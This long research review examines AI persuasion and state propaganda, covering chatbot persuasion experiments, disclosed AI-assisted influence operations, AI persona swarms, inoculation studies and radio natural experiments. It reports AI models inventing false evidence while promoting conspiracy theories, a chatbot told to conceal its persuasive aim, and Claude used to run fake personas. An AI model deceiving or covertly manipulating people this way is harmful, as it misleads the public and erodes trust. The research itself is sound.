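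The spending is not a good test of chatbots either. The AI that beat champion debaters did so by answering people at length, which a 30-second AI-generated advertisement can't do. The president's party also usually loses seats in midterm elections, so Republicans might have done even worse without AI.

Campaigns also use AI in ways that would be hard to detect by counting messages. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republicans testing ads on Aaru, a platform that simulates groups of voters and predicts their reactions. This could make human-written messages more persuasive. But Hewitt and colleagues' archive of earlier ads suggests that choosing better ads gains a campaign a point or less in a presidential race.

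Tadepalli makes a stronger case when he argues, like Rand, that getting people's attention is the hard part. His evidence makes a huge effect unlikely, but it doesn't rule out one large enough to decide a close race. A campaign could test for such an effect by texting a random half of its list and then surveying both halves.

### The cost of persuading a voter

The difficulty of getting people's attention also limits how much money AI can save campaigns. The Oxford researcher Felix Simon (2026) reports in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Those figures include the cost of reaching people. A campaign with $1 million could therefore persuade about 13,000 to 21,000 voters with AI, compared with 10,000 without it. Campaigns would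 welcome this saving, but it is modest because AI makes only the conversation itself almost free. They would still have to pay to find people and get them to talk, even with a smarter chatbot.

At those prices, raising an unwanted ruler's support from 20 to 50 percent in a country of a million people would cost between $14 million and $23 million, which any occupying army would be willing to pay. That estimate is far too low, because it is based on American voters, and the people an occupier most needs to persuade are the least likely to reply. The gains would also fade, so the occupier would have to pay again. But the calculation suggests that a lack of money isn't what has stopped rich countries from persuading hostile populations.

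### Default assistants

An assistant that people already use every day doesn't have to get their attention first. Among a million people like Velez and colleagues' participants, a shift of 1 percentage point would put about 10,000 more people on the side the chatbot argued for. That is at least 20 times the initial gain from texting a million people, even though the persuasion is much weaker. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from a loss of 16,000 people to a gain of 37,000, and it concerns an issue on which few people have firm opinions. But the advantage comes from the size of the audience, and some assistants have hundreds of millions of users.

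People rarely give these assistants a chance to influence their votes directly. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and only 0.01 percent included a request for a voting recommendation. More broadly, 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Someone who has 30 conversations a month would have one or two of these on average, so opportunities for influence would be more common over a year than the percentages suggest. But these conversations are probably concentrated among people who follow politics closely, whose views are usually the hardest to change.

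Secrecy is also harder to maintain with a large audience. Outsiders can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and compare its answers, and an instruction that affects millions of users will affect the testers too. A government could ban such tests at home. It could also require people to talk to its chatbot, for example before they receive a benefit. That would raise the response rate to nearly 100 percent, but it would also give people a good reason to pretend to agree.

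### What AI companies have found

Some persuaders hide who they are. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations that used its models, and it rates many of them on the Breakout Scale. Ben Nimmo, who now investigates these operations for the company, devised the scale in 2020. It measures how far a campaign spreads:

| Category | How far the campaign spreads | A case that OpenAI gave this rating |
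|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread beyond its own community | False posts that ChatGPT user data had leaked |
| 2 | Several platforms, with little sign that real people shared it | An Iranian campaign of social media comments |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread to real audiences | A fake think tank promoting a pro-Russian index |
| 4 | Real news outlets | Iranian articles under false names |
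| 5 | Prominent people repeat or respond to it | A Russian-run research centre in Latin America |
| 6 | A policy response or a call for violence | – |

The early operations did poorly. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024) reports that none of the first five operations scored above 2. Tadepalli notes that some operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. He concludes that even the most motivated and unscrupulous attempts at AI persuasion fail.

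Later cases make that conclusion look out of date. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October 2026, describes two campaigns that spread much further. The Russian one was the first OpenAI had rated Category 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), its operators controlled a "Social Research Center" through a fictitious woman, Mia Clark. The centre hired people in Latin America who apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, adds that these employees, rather than an AI, seem to have produced much of the centre's published research.

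In reports to a superior, the operators said that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address to pose as the education authority in Lima, Peru, and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles detest. Stories matching this account appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and some quoted a Polish member of the European Parliament. But the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI did not accept their claims of success.

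The Iranian campaign invented seven journalists and got almost 100 articles into small and medium-sized online outlets. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the campaign published more after the war between the United States and Iran began. AI probably made a real difference here, because it helped the operators write English that editors took for a genuine journalist's work. The operators also posted many social media comments, which hardly anyone noticed.

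OpenAI judged that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write their internal reports. Across 30 operations, OpenAI found that those that got into real media usually reached more people than those relying on fake accounts. The successful operators had to deceive a few editors and employees, who then passed the message on to readers who trusted them.

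A high rating is not evidence that anyone changed their mind. The hoax in Peru may have spread because it confirmed what some Poles already thought about Ukraine. CyberScoop reports that China-linked campaigns used a similar tactic, joining an existing argument about data centres through fake American accounts, but attracted little attention. Even reach is hard to judge. In 2024, OpenAI placed an operation called "Stop News" in Category 3, largely because of its apparent partnerships with other organisations. In August 2025, the main X account of "Newstop Africa", one of the operation's brands, had 172 followers.

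DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, concludes that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that their effect on public opinion remains uncertain. She mentions Iranian state propagandists who used Claude to draft the doctrine for their campaigns, which may matter more than any single post Claude wrote. Bezhan, in *Anthropic Disrupts Iran’s Use Of Claude To Spread Propaganda, Spy On Dissidents*, reports that Iranian users also used Claude to spy on ethnic minorities and dissidents. A government can combine surveillance with persuasion by using a list of dissidents to choose which people to persuade or arrest.

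These reports cover only the operations that the companies caught, and the best-run ones may be the least likely to get caught. Companies also can't see what people do with open models on their own computers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and none of the influence operations it describes used the company's most capable classes of model. The disclosed cases are therefore a poor guide to what those models could do for a skilled propagandist.

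### AI swarms and false consensus

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2026), Schroeder and colleagues, including Nick Bostrom and David Rand, argue that one operator could soon run thousands of AI personas, each with its own memory and personality. The personas could join online communities, coordinate, test messages and drop the ones that failed, with little human supervision. By agreeing with one another in many places at once, they could make an unpopular opinion look widely held without needing to win arguments.

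In a small community, a few dozen fake accounts could make a government look much more popular. Suppose that 10 of the 40 regular members of a forum support the government. If 30 fake members join and praise it, apparent support rises from 25 to 57 percent. In Kuran's model, this lowers S, the opposition's apparent share of support, and may keep real opponents quiet. An enemy of the government could use the same method to make the opposition look larger. A swarm of fake accounts could also try to split an alliance by posing as members of each faction and insulting the others.

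Some evidence supports the first step of the argument, that false signs of popularity influence people. In *Social Influence Bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single fake "up" vote, which raised their final scores by 25 percent on average. Fake "down" votes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them, so it may be easier to make something look popular than unpopular. The experiment measured votes on comments, which take much less commitment than supporting a government.

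There is also some evidence that AI can run the accounts. In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that an influence-for-hire business had used Claude to manage more than 100 personas and decide when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts, but none of their content went viral. Tadepalli points to hundreds of fake accounts that argued against restrictions on the sale of Nvidia's AI chips, but doubts they persuaded anyone. He doesn't measure their effect, which would be difficult because a successful swarm would look like a genuine change in public opinion.

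The forecast's mechanism is plausible, but its early examples had little visible success. The forecast is most convincing where people judge what others think mainly from strangers online. People in a village under occupation also hear from relatives and neighbours, and can usually tell without going online how many of them support the government.

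## Experiments on backlash, inoculation and competing messages

If arguing for a position often turned people against it, an AI that argued more would only increase opposition. Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010) made such backlash look like a serious obstacle to persuasion. Participants read mock news articles, some of which corrected a false claim. Conservatives who read that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that such weapons had been found there.

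Larger tests mostly found no backlash. Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood showed 8,100 people corrections on 36 topics and detected backlash on only one, the Iraqi weapons, according to Poynter (2016). That backlash disappeared when they worded the correction more simply. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2017), Wood and Porter extended the tests to 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and found that none of the corrections triggered backlash. Guess and Coppock also found none in the three survey experiments reported in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), even under conditions that should in theory favour it.

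Nyhan now thinks that backlash does not explain why false beliefs survive. In *Why the Backfire Effect Does Not Explain the Durability of Political Misperceptions* (2021), he puts more weight on politicians and media outlets that keep reinforcing these beliefs, and on the ties between false claims and group identities.

There may be exceptions, such as the canvassers who opposed campaign finance reform but seemed to strengthen support for it. The experiments also measure averages, so a few people could harden their views while many more soften theirs. But a persuader that makes its case rarely reduces average support for its position, so it can try many arguments with little risk.

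### Backlash against the sender

People can accept part of an argument and still resent whoever is behind it. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. One group saw no disclosure, another saw a prominent notice that they were talking to an AI, and a third saw both the notice and the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its persuasive goal.

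Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who received no disclosure, but by only 6.3 points among those who had read the instructions. Those who had read them also found the conversation more manipulative, argued back more and wanted stronger penalties for the campaign. Still, they were not measurably angrier, and on average they moved towards the chatbot's position.

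These people learned what the chatbot was doing before they talked to it, and the policies were ordinary British ones. Someone who discovers that a hostile government has been writing their favourite newsletter may react much more strongly, as some audiences of foreign broadcasts have. They may also struggle to work out which of their beliefs came from the newsletter. An occupying army that passes off its messages as coming from local people risks the same reaction if it is found out.

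Telling participants that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. Support rose by 13.1 points among those who got this notice, and the researchers could rule out any effect of the notice larger than 3.7 points. The result matters for regulation because European Union law has required companies since August 2026 to tell users when they are talking to an AI. One explanation is that participants didn't need the notice, since at least 98 percent of them in every group knew they had talked to a chatbot.

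That can't be the whole explanation, because labels also do little when people are unsure who wrote something. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Without a label, only 31 percent thought an AI had written it. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Messages labelled as AI-written were about as persuasive as unlabelled ones. They were about 1 point less persuasive than those credited to a human expert, a difference that could easily be chance.

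The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that some earlier experiments found a penalty for AI authorship. But in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025), an AI was equally good at talking people out of conspiracy theories whether the researchers presented it as an AI or as a human expert. People seem to care more about a persuader's aims than about whether it is a machine.

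### Inoculation

The psychologist William McGuire proposed in 1961 that people could build up resistance to persuasion as they do to disease. Inoculation means warning people of a manipulative argument and refuting a weak form of it, so that they resist the full form later. McGuire studied beliefs that hardly anyone questions, and thought inoculation would fail once someone had challenged a belief. But according to 1619 Education, the psychologist Sander van der Linden argued that it could also help people who had already met the misleading argument. A 2010 meta-analysis cited in *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) found that the protection extends to arguments the treatment didn't cover.

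Refuting every false claim in advance would be endless work, so newer versions of inoculation teach people to recognise manipulation techniques. Some use online games, such as *Bad News*. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested 90-second videos about five techniques, including scapegoating and false choices. In the first five experiments, people who watched a video got better at recognising its technique in invented posts, by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. Their decisions about what to share improved less, by 0.10 to 0.22 standard deviations.

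The effect was much smaller outside the laboratory. The researchers ran two of the videos as YouTube advertisements and asked some viewers a single question within a day. These viewers did slightly better than similar users who had not seen the videos. If about half of people would have answered correctly without the videos, the improvement was 4 or 5 percentage points.

Answering a question about manipulation is also easier than noticing it unprompted. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, showed people the video about emotional language partway through a simulated feed. In four experiments with 3,832 people, the video reduced sharing of manipulative posts when the feed consisted entirely of posts invented to test that technique, but had no reliable effect when the feed contained real posts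 or a mixture of techniques.

The training also wears off. In one experiment described in *Inoculating against the spread of Islamophobic and radical-Islamist disinformation*, the benefits of a 15-minute game disappeared within two months, but lasted for at least three when researchers kept testing the players. In *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) found that resistance lasts longer when boosters strengthen people's memory of the training. A population could maintain its resistance this way, but someone would have to keep organising the boosters.

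### Better judgement or more suspicion?

Suppose people read 100 false stories and 100 true ones, and reject 60 of the false and 20 of the true. After training, they reject 75 of the false stories. If they still reject only 20 true stories, they have become better at telling true from false, an ability researchers call discernment. But if they now reject 34 true stories, the standard model of such judgements implies that their discernment hasn't changed and they have only become more suspicious.

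Early studies of inoculation often failed to separate these two possibilities. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified inoculation interventions do not improve discrimination between true and fake news*, reanalysed five studies of *Bad News* and a similar game, and found that players became more suspicious but no better at telling true news from false. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* reports four new replications with much the same result. The problem may extend beyond games, since Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found a similar side effect when they tested common measures against misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong.

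Supporters of inoculation replied with more data. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found better discernment without extra suspicion. A rival analysis of 30 experiments, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, found the reverse. Inoculation did not improve discernment, while paying people for correct answers improved it without making them more suspicious.

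Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that all 33 experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as false stories that were unrealistically easy to spot, adding more experiments like them would not remove it. Stafford finds the new analysis fairly convincing anyway. But the independent replications and the results from simulated feeds suggest that any gain in discernment in ordinary life is small.

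People also need less help judging news than the comparison with disease implies. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), a review covering 194,438 participants in 40 countries, found that people were good at telling true stories from false ones and tended to be too sceptical rather than too trusting. Making people more suspicious would therefore also hurt journalists and opposition parties trying to tell them the truth.

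### Warnings about AI persuaders

A short warning can make a chatbot less persuasive. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants read a warning that people can instruct AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. Participants then talked to an AI trying to change their minds about housing policy or one of 15 other political questions. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48 percent (95 percent range, 37 to 60 percent).

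Telling people which side the AI would argue for did not detectably increase the protection. The warning therefore doesn't have to identify a particular plot, which makes it much easier to give to a whole population. The warning also had no detectable effect on people's general trust in AI.

However, participants read the warning just before the conversation, and the experiments did not test whether it would also make them ignore good advice from an AI. The warning reduced the AI's effect but did not make anyone immune. If it reduced the effect of the AI that beat champion debaters by the same proportion, that effect would fall from 12.9 points to about 6.7, roughly what professional canvassers achieved without a warning.

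### AI arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Truth might have a natural advantage in an argument, because there is usually more good evidence for true claims than for false ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. To take part, people had to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. An AI then argued for or against the theory, and in three of the experiments it was allowed to invent evidence.

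| AI model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Change when it argued against (points) | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
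| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

The AI did not consistently change average beliefs more when it argued against a conspiracy theory than when it argued for it. In the first two experiments, participants even rated the AI as more informative and less adversarial when it argued for the theory, perhaps partly because they already found the theory somewhat plausible. Large changes in belief were more common when the AI argued against the theory. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points when it argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued for it.

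Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it almost two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, but made little difference to how well it refuted them. This was partly because in about 15 percent of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often argued against the theory instead. It was also less persuasive when it did promote the theory. When OpenAI's later GPT-5.2 was asked to promote a theory, it usually argued against it even without an accuracy instruction, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points.

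A persuader can mislead people with true statements, so an accuracy rule is not a complete defence. For example, an AI could list every odd detail of an assassination and leave out the ordinary explanations. Fact-checkers who examined each sentence separately would find nothing to correct.

Correcting the false claims afterwards worked very well. After an AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it might have lied to them, and had a second AI rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant who began 49 percent sure that the government spreads "chemtrails" to control behaviour was 99 percent sure after talking to standard GPT-4o, and 10 percent sure after the correction. But the researchers corrected the claims immediately and admitted to the deception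 they had arranged, neither of which a propagandist would do.

Participants in the fourth experiment also wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation. When the AI argued against a theory, the share who would publicly support it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok argued for one, private belief rose by more than 20 points, but the share who would publicly support it rose by only about 9, which could have been chance. People may hold back because they worry that repeating something doubtful would hurt their reputation. In Kuran's terms, the AI's arguments for a theory changed private preferences much more than the apparent size of each camp. A ruler who wanted people to see support all around them would need to do more than convince each person privately.

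### Why a rival message matters

In experiments published in 2007, the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman studied what happens when people hear more than one side of an issue. They used frames, which are ways of presenting an issue that stress one consideration. When an extremist group asks to hold a rally, for example, one frame might stress free speech and another public safety. A strong frame changed opinions when people heard it alone, but when they heard strong frames from both sides, the effects largely cancelled out. The quality of a frame mattered more than how often people heard it, so repetition could not make up for a weak argument.

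Two equally persuasive AIs would therefore largely cancel out, but only if both reached the same people. Suppose the government's chatbot reaches everyone and moves them by 12.9 points, while an equally persuasive opposition chatbot reaches one person in ten. If the effects add up, average opinion still moves about 11.6 points in the government's favour. Blocking the opposition's chatbot would help the government much more than improving its own by a few points.

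In experiments published in 2010, Chong and Druckman found that when days or weeks separated two opposing messages, most people gave more weight to the later one because the effect of the first had faded. People who had thought carefully about the first message were more likely to stick with it. If 40 percent of the first AI's 12.9-point effect remained after a month, an equally persuasive rival speaking then would end up almost 8 points ahead. Recency may also partly explain why the corrections in Costello and colleagues' experiments worked, since the correction always came last.

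### When these defences fail

A government that controls every channel can block corrections as well as rival messages, and it decides whether its own AI has to be accurate. It can also use inoculation, because the method works whether or not the protected belief is true. Before an election, state television could warn viewers that foreigners will call the vote rigged, then refute a weak version of the charge. Viewers who later heard real evidence of fraud might dismiss it as the trick they had been warned about.

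Warnings and disclosure also fail if people never learn they are a target. As Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note, a disclosure depends on what the chatbot's operator chooses to report, and a covert operator would report nothing. A general warning would not depend on the operator, but people who saw it every day might stop noticing it. Hiding the attempt can also make it less persuasive, as the weak effect of the covert remarks about basic income showed.

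Even in a free society, the people who most need a correction may not see it. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025) notes that fact-checks on social media often miss those most vulnerable to misinformation. Claims made by a chatbot in private are harder to correct, because journalists and opposition parties can't answer a claim they never saw. They would depend on users to show them the conversation, and a user who found it convincing would have little reason to do so.

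## Natural experiments on state propaganda and censorship

Governments that control the media rarely let researchers choose at random who hears their propaganda, but geography sometimes provides a substitute. A hill can block a radio signal from one village but not the next. If the two villages are otherwise alike, a later difference in how their people vote or behave is probably due to the broadcasts. Social scientists call this a natural experiment because it resembles a randomised trial, although no researcher decided which village would receive the signal.

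Comparing villages with good and poor reception can mislead if the villages also differ in other ways. Governments build transmitters where they want an audience, and places near a transmitter may be richer or more loyal. Researchers therefore compare places at similar altitudes and distances from the transmitter, so that most of the remaining variation in reception comes from the terrain between the transmitter and each place. They also check that reception is unrelated to things the broadcasts couldn't have changed, such as a village's distance from a main road. The results cover months or years of broadcasting and often come from votes or court records, which don't depend on people telling an interviewer what they think.

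### German radio before and after 1933

Germany provides an unusually good test because the same transmitters carried propaganda first against the Nazis and then for them. From 1929, the governments of the Weimar Republic used radio to broadcast political news in their own favour. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his party took over the stations before the election of 5 March. *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015) compares areas with better and worse access to radio. The Nazi vote grew more slowly where more people could listen while the republic controlled the stations, but this effect reversed in the March 1933 campaign.

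If radio listeners had been more urban or better educated than other Germans, that would have affected the results in the same direction throughout. The results reversed within weeks, which suggests that the content of the broadcasts mattered.

Still, radio was one influence among many. A hostile government's control of the most modern medium of the day slowed the Nazis but did not stop them. Their share of the vote rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 37.4 percent in July 1932, while unemployment climbed to about six million.

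Once in power, the Nazis used radio to recruit party members and to encourage people to attack and denounce Jews. Antisemitic broadcasts worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism and had the opposite effect where antisemitism had historically been weak.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority, and the radio station RTLM urged ordinary Hutus to join in. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used maps of the country's hills to predict which parts of 1,065 villages could receive RTLM. He then compared villages in the same district by how many people local courts later prosecuted.

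A one-standard-deviation increase in RTLM coverage raised participation in the violence by 12 to 13 percent. Coverage by another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 of the roughly 509,000 prosecutions, or 10 percent, to RTLM.

The effect on organised militias was larger, at about 22,000 of 77,000 prosecutions. Most of it spread from village to village, with coverage in neighbouring villages accounting for about 16,000 of these militia members and coverage in people's own villages for about 6,000. Interviews with perpetrators suggest that this happened because the broadcasts persuaded a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

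These estimates depend on predicted radio reception, because nobody recorded who listened. Only about a third of households owned a radio, and some people in villages without a signal may have heard the station elsewhere. The number of prosecutions is also an imperfect measure of the number of killers.

Besides persuading Hutus, RTLM told them that the government would not punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that anyone who refused to take part was an accomplice of the enemy. The threat was credible, since soldiers and militias killed thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide. A listener could have joined in without changing his mind about Tutsis. In Kuran's model, such broadcasts raise f, the reward for being seen on the government's side, and can leave x, the private preference, unchanged. The same words from a station without an army's backing would probably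 have led fewer people to take part.

### Broadcasts from a hostile neighbour

Propaganda that crosses a border can strengthen nationalism on the other side. In *Cross-border Media and Nationalism*, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012) studied a part of Croatia that Serbian forces had occupied until 1995. Using a portable receiver, they found that 16 of the 139 villages they visited could pick up Serbian public radio. In the 2007 election, reception raised the vote for extreme nationalist Croatian parties by 2.3 percentage points, from a base of about 7 percent. Villages with reception were also more likely to have graffiti calling for violence against Serbs.

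Sixteen villages is a small sample, but an analysis of 417 villages using calculated signal strength found a similar result. Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand, had no such effect. In a laboratory experiment with 80 Croatian students, those who heard clips of Serbian public radio became more hostile to Serbs than those who heard only Croatian stations. Clips from a more neutral Serbian station had a weaker effect.

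Serbian public radio made these programmes for Serbs. Croats who tuned in, often for the old Yugoslav songs, overheard a former enemy celebrating its own nation. Nobody was trying to persuade them, so their reaction differs from the backlash that psychologists mostly failed to find in the laboratory. They learned something about their neighbour, and a rational listener might have responded by voting for a more hostile party. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that the radio changed the votes of 3 to 4 percent of those it reached, which is low for a media study.

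Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, compared Ukrainian settlements near the Russian border that could receive Russian television with neighbours that could not. In the 2014 elections, shortly after Russia annexed Crimea, reception increased average support for pro-Russian candidates. The gain came from places that had supported such candidates before, while people who already disliked Russia either didn't respond or turned further against it. Surveys indicated that the broadcasts had changed attitudes as well as bringing existing supporters to the polls.

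In a survey reported by openDemocracy, 30 percent of Ukrainian adults outside Crimea trusted Russia's main state channel, compared with 62 percent in the eastern regions of Donetsk, Luhansk and Kharkiv.

In American advertising experiments, ads usually shifted Democrats' and Republicans' views slightly in the same direction. The Ukrainians' views diverged, perhaps because the messages came from a foreign state that had just seized part of their country. People who trust that state and people who fear it will draw different conclusions from the same news report.

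The average effect therefore depends on how many listeners already sympathise with the station. Suppose a station gains 5 points of support among sympathisers and loses 3 points among everyone else. Where 60 percent of people sympathise, average support rises by 1.8 points. Where only 20 percent do, it falls by 1.4 points. Most occupying armies face an audience more like the second one. Peisakhin argued in Hromadske's *This Is What Russian Propaganda Really Does To People* that heavily biased coverage entrenches existing political divisions, so a foreign power that only wants to divide a country could be satisfied with either result.

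### Textbooks

A government has an easier task at home, where it can write the textbooks. China introduced a new high school curriculum in the 2000s, and its provinces adopted it in different years. Cantoni, Chen and colleagues used these differences in timing to measure the curriculum's effect on students' attitudes. Suppose one province switched in 2006 and another in 2008. Students who started high school in 2007 used new textbooks only in the first province, while those who started in 2005 used old ones in both. If the gap in attitudes between the provinces is wider for the 2007 entrants than for the 2005 entrants, the curriculum is the likely cause.

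VoxEU's *Curriculum and ideology* reports on a survey of nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces. The government had stated the views it wanted students to hold, including that state-owned enterprises had virtues, so the researchers could match their questions to its aims. Students who had used the new textbooks thought better of China's system of government, held different views on democracy and were more sceptical of free markets. The evidence on their behaviour was mixed.

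Peking University students are among the best in the country at learning the answers examiners want, and some may have given the new textbook's answers without believing them. That would be one explanation for the weaker evidence on behaviour. But the study compares two curricula written by the same government, so it measures the effect of revising the textbooks, not the effect of what both versions taught. The total effect of schooling could therefore be much larger.

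### Forbidden news and foreign television

Censorship would be fragile if most people were eager to get round it. Two members of Cantoni's team, Yuyu Chen and David Yang, tested this in *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019) by giving university students in Beijing free access to the uncensored internet for 18 months. About half never used it, and hardly any of the others spent time on foreign news sites.

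Chen and Yang also paid some students for a few months to answer quizzes about news on foreign sites. These students kept reading these sites after the payments stopped. They knew more about censored events, and their plans and their views of the government and the economy changed. These changes lasted for as long as the study followed them. But the students passed on little of what they had learned to their roommates. Chen and Yang calculated that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more people had access to the open internet.

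Censorship can work even if nobody believes the official story. Many of the students had no strong interest in reading foreign news because they had never learned what was in it.

East Germany's censorship was much less complete. Most of its people could watch West German television, but people around Dresden lived too far from the transmitters. Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared the two groups in *Opium for the Masses* (2009), using surveys from the late 1980s by East Germany's institute for youth research. People who could watch the Western channels were more satisfied with life in East Germany and with its regime. They suggest that viewers used Western television mainly as entertainment, which made a dull and restricted life easier to bear.

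The regime collapsed within about a year of those surveys. Contented viewers had apparently tolerated the government while it looked permanent, rather than believed in its right to rule.

### Propaganda as a show of strength

A lot of state propaganda is too crude to convince many people, but *Propaganda as Signaling* (Haifeng Huang, 2015) argues that it can still be useful to the government. Filling every classroom and news bulletin with slogans takes money and organisation, so people who don't believe the slogans can still conclude that the government is strong. Huang surveyed Chinese university students and found that those with more exposure to political education were no more satisfied with the government, but they thought it was better at keeping control and were less willing to take part in dissent.

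*The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (Huang, 2018) reports experimental evidence that heavy-handed propaganda lowered people's opinion of the Chinese government but also made them less willing to protest. In Kuran's terms, it moved private preferences (x) towards the opposition while making open opposition look more dangerous. The government lost some legitimacy but gained acquiescence, which helps a ruler in the short term but leaves more people ready to join a revolt if the government ever looks weak.

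### What people tell pollsters

A poll may not distinguish between believers, people who are afraid and people who have heard only one side. Using list experiments in Russia in 2015, Timothy Frye and colleagues estimated that about 80 percent of people supported Vladimir Putin, within 10 points of what people said when asked directly. Most of his support therefore looked sincere at the time. The same team later warned that list experiments can understate support, so a gap between the two methods does not always reflect fear.

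People's answers also depend on the setting. Volkov (2018), in *Do Russians Really Believe Moscow Didn’t Interfere Abroad?*, reported that Russians were far more likely in informal conversation than in polls to accept that their country might have interfered abroad. They may have treated the pollster's question as a test of loyalty.

Some researchers think Russians repeat propaganda out of caution, and others think they believe it because they hear nothing else. Shirikov (2024), in *Filtering the News*, adds that many Russians prefer propaganda and avoid independent reporting. A Russian scholar interviewed in Columbia Journalism Review's *How does propaganda work?* explained that the absurd story of a Nazi government in Kyiv drew on what the public already believed. That agrees with Mercier's view of mass persuasion and with the results from Germany and Ukraine.

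Trust in state media may matter more than repeated exposure to it. *How biased media generate support for the ruling authorities* analysed a representative survey of Russians and found that support for the authorities was linked to finding state news credible, but found no detectable effect of how often people saw it. A survey can't easily establish whether the trust or the support came first, though, since people who like a president have a reason to believe state television.

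### Years instead of weeks

The effects of a short campaign fade, which limits what repetition can achieve. Long control of information could raise that limit by increasing r, the share of any gain that survives to the next week. Under such control, pupils revise their lessons for exams, their friends have learned the same things, and no rival contradicts the teacher. With a weekly gain of 2 points, increasing r from 0.5 to 0.95 would raise the limit from 4 points to 40. Nobody has measured r in a dictatorship, but an ordinary message could have a large effect if that effect faded slowly enough.

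Beliefs that people learn young can outlast the government that taught them. *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, 2015) used surveys from 1996 and 2006 and found that Germans who had grown up under the Nazis were still more antisemitic than those born earlier or later, especially in areas where antisemitism had been common before 1933. *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)* (Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln, 2007) found that East Germans still wanted the state to do more for people than West Germans did, and estimated that the difference would take one or two generations to disappear.

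But in the free election of March 1990, the renamed East German ruling party won only 16 percent of the vote, after running the schools for 40 years. It seems to have taught many people that the state should look after them without convincing them that the Communists should run it.

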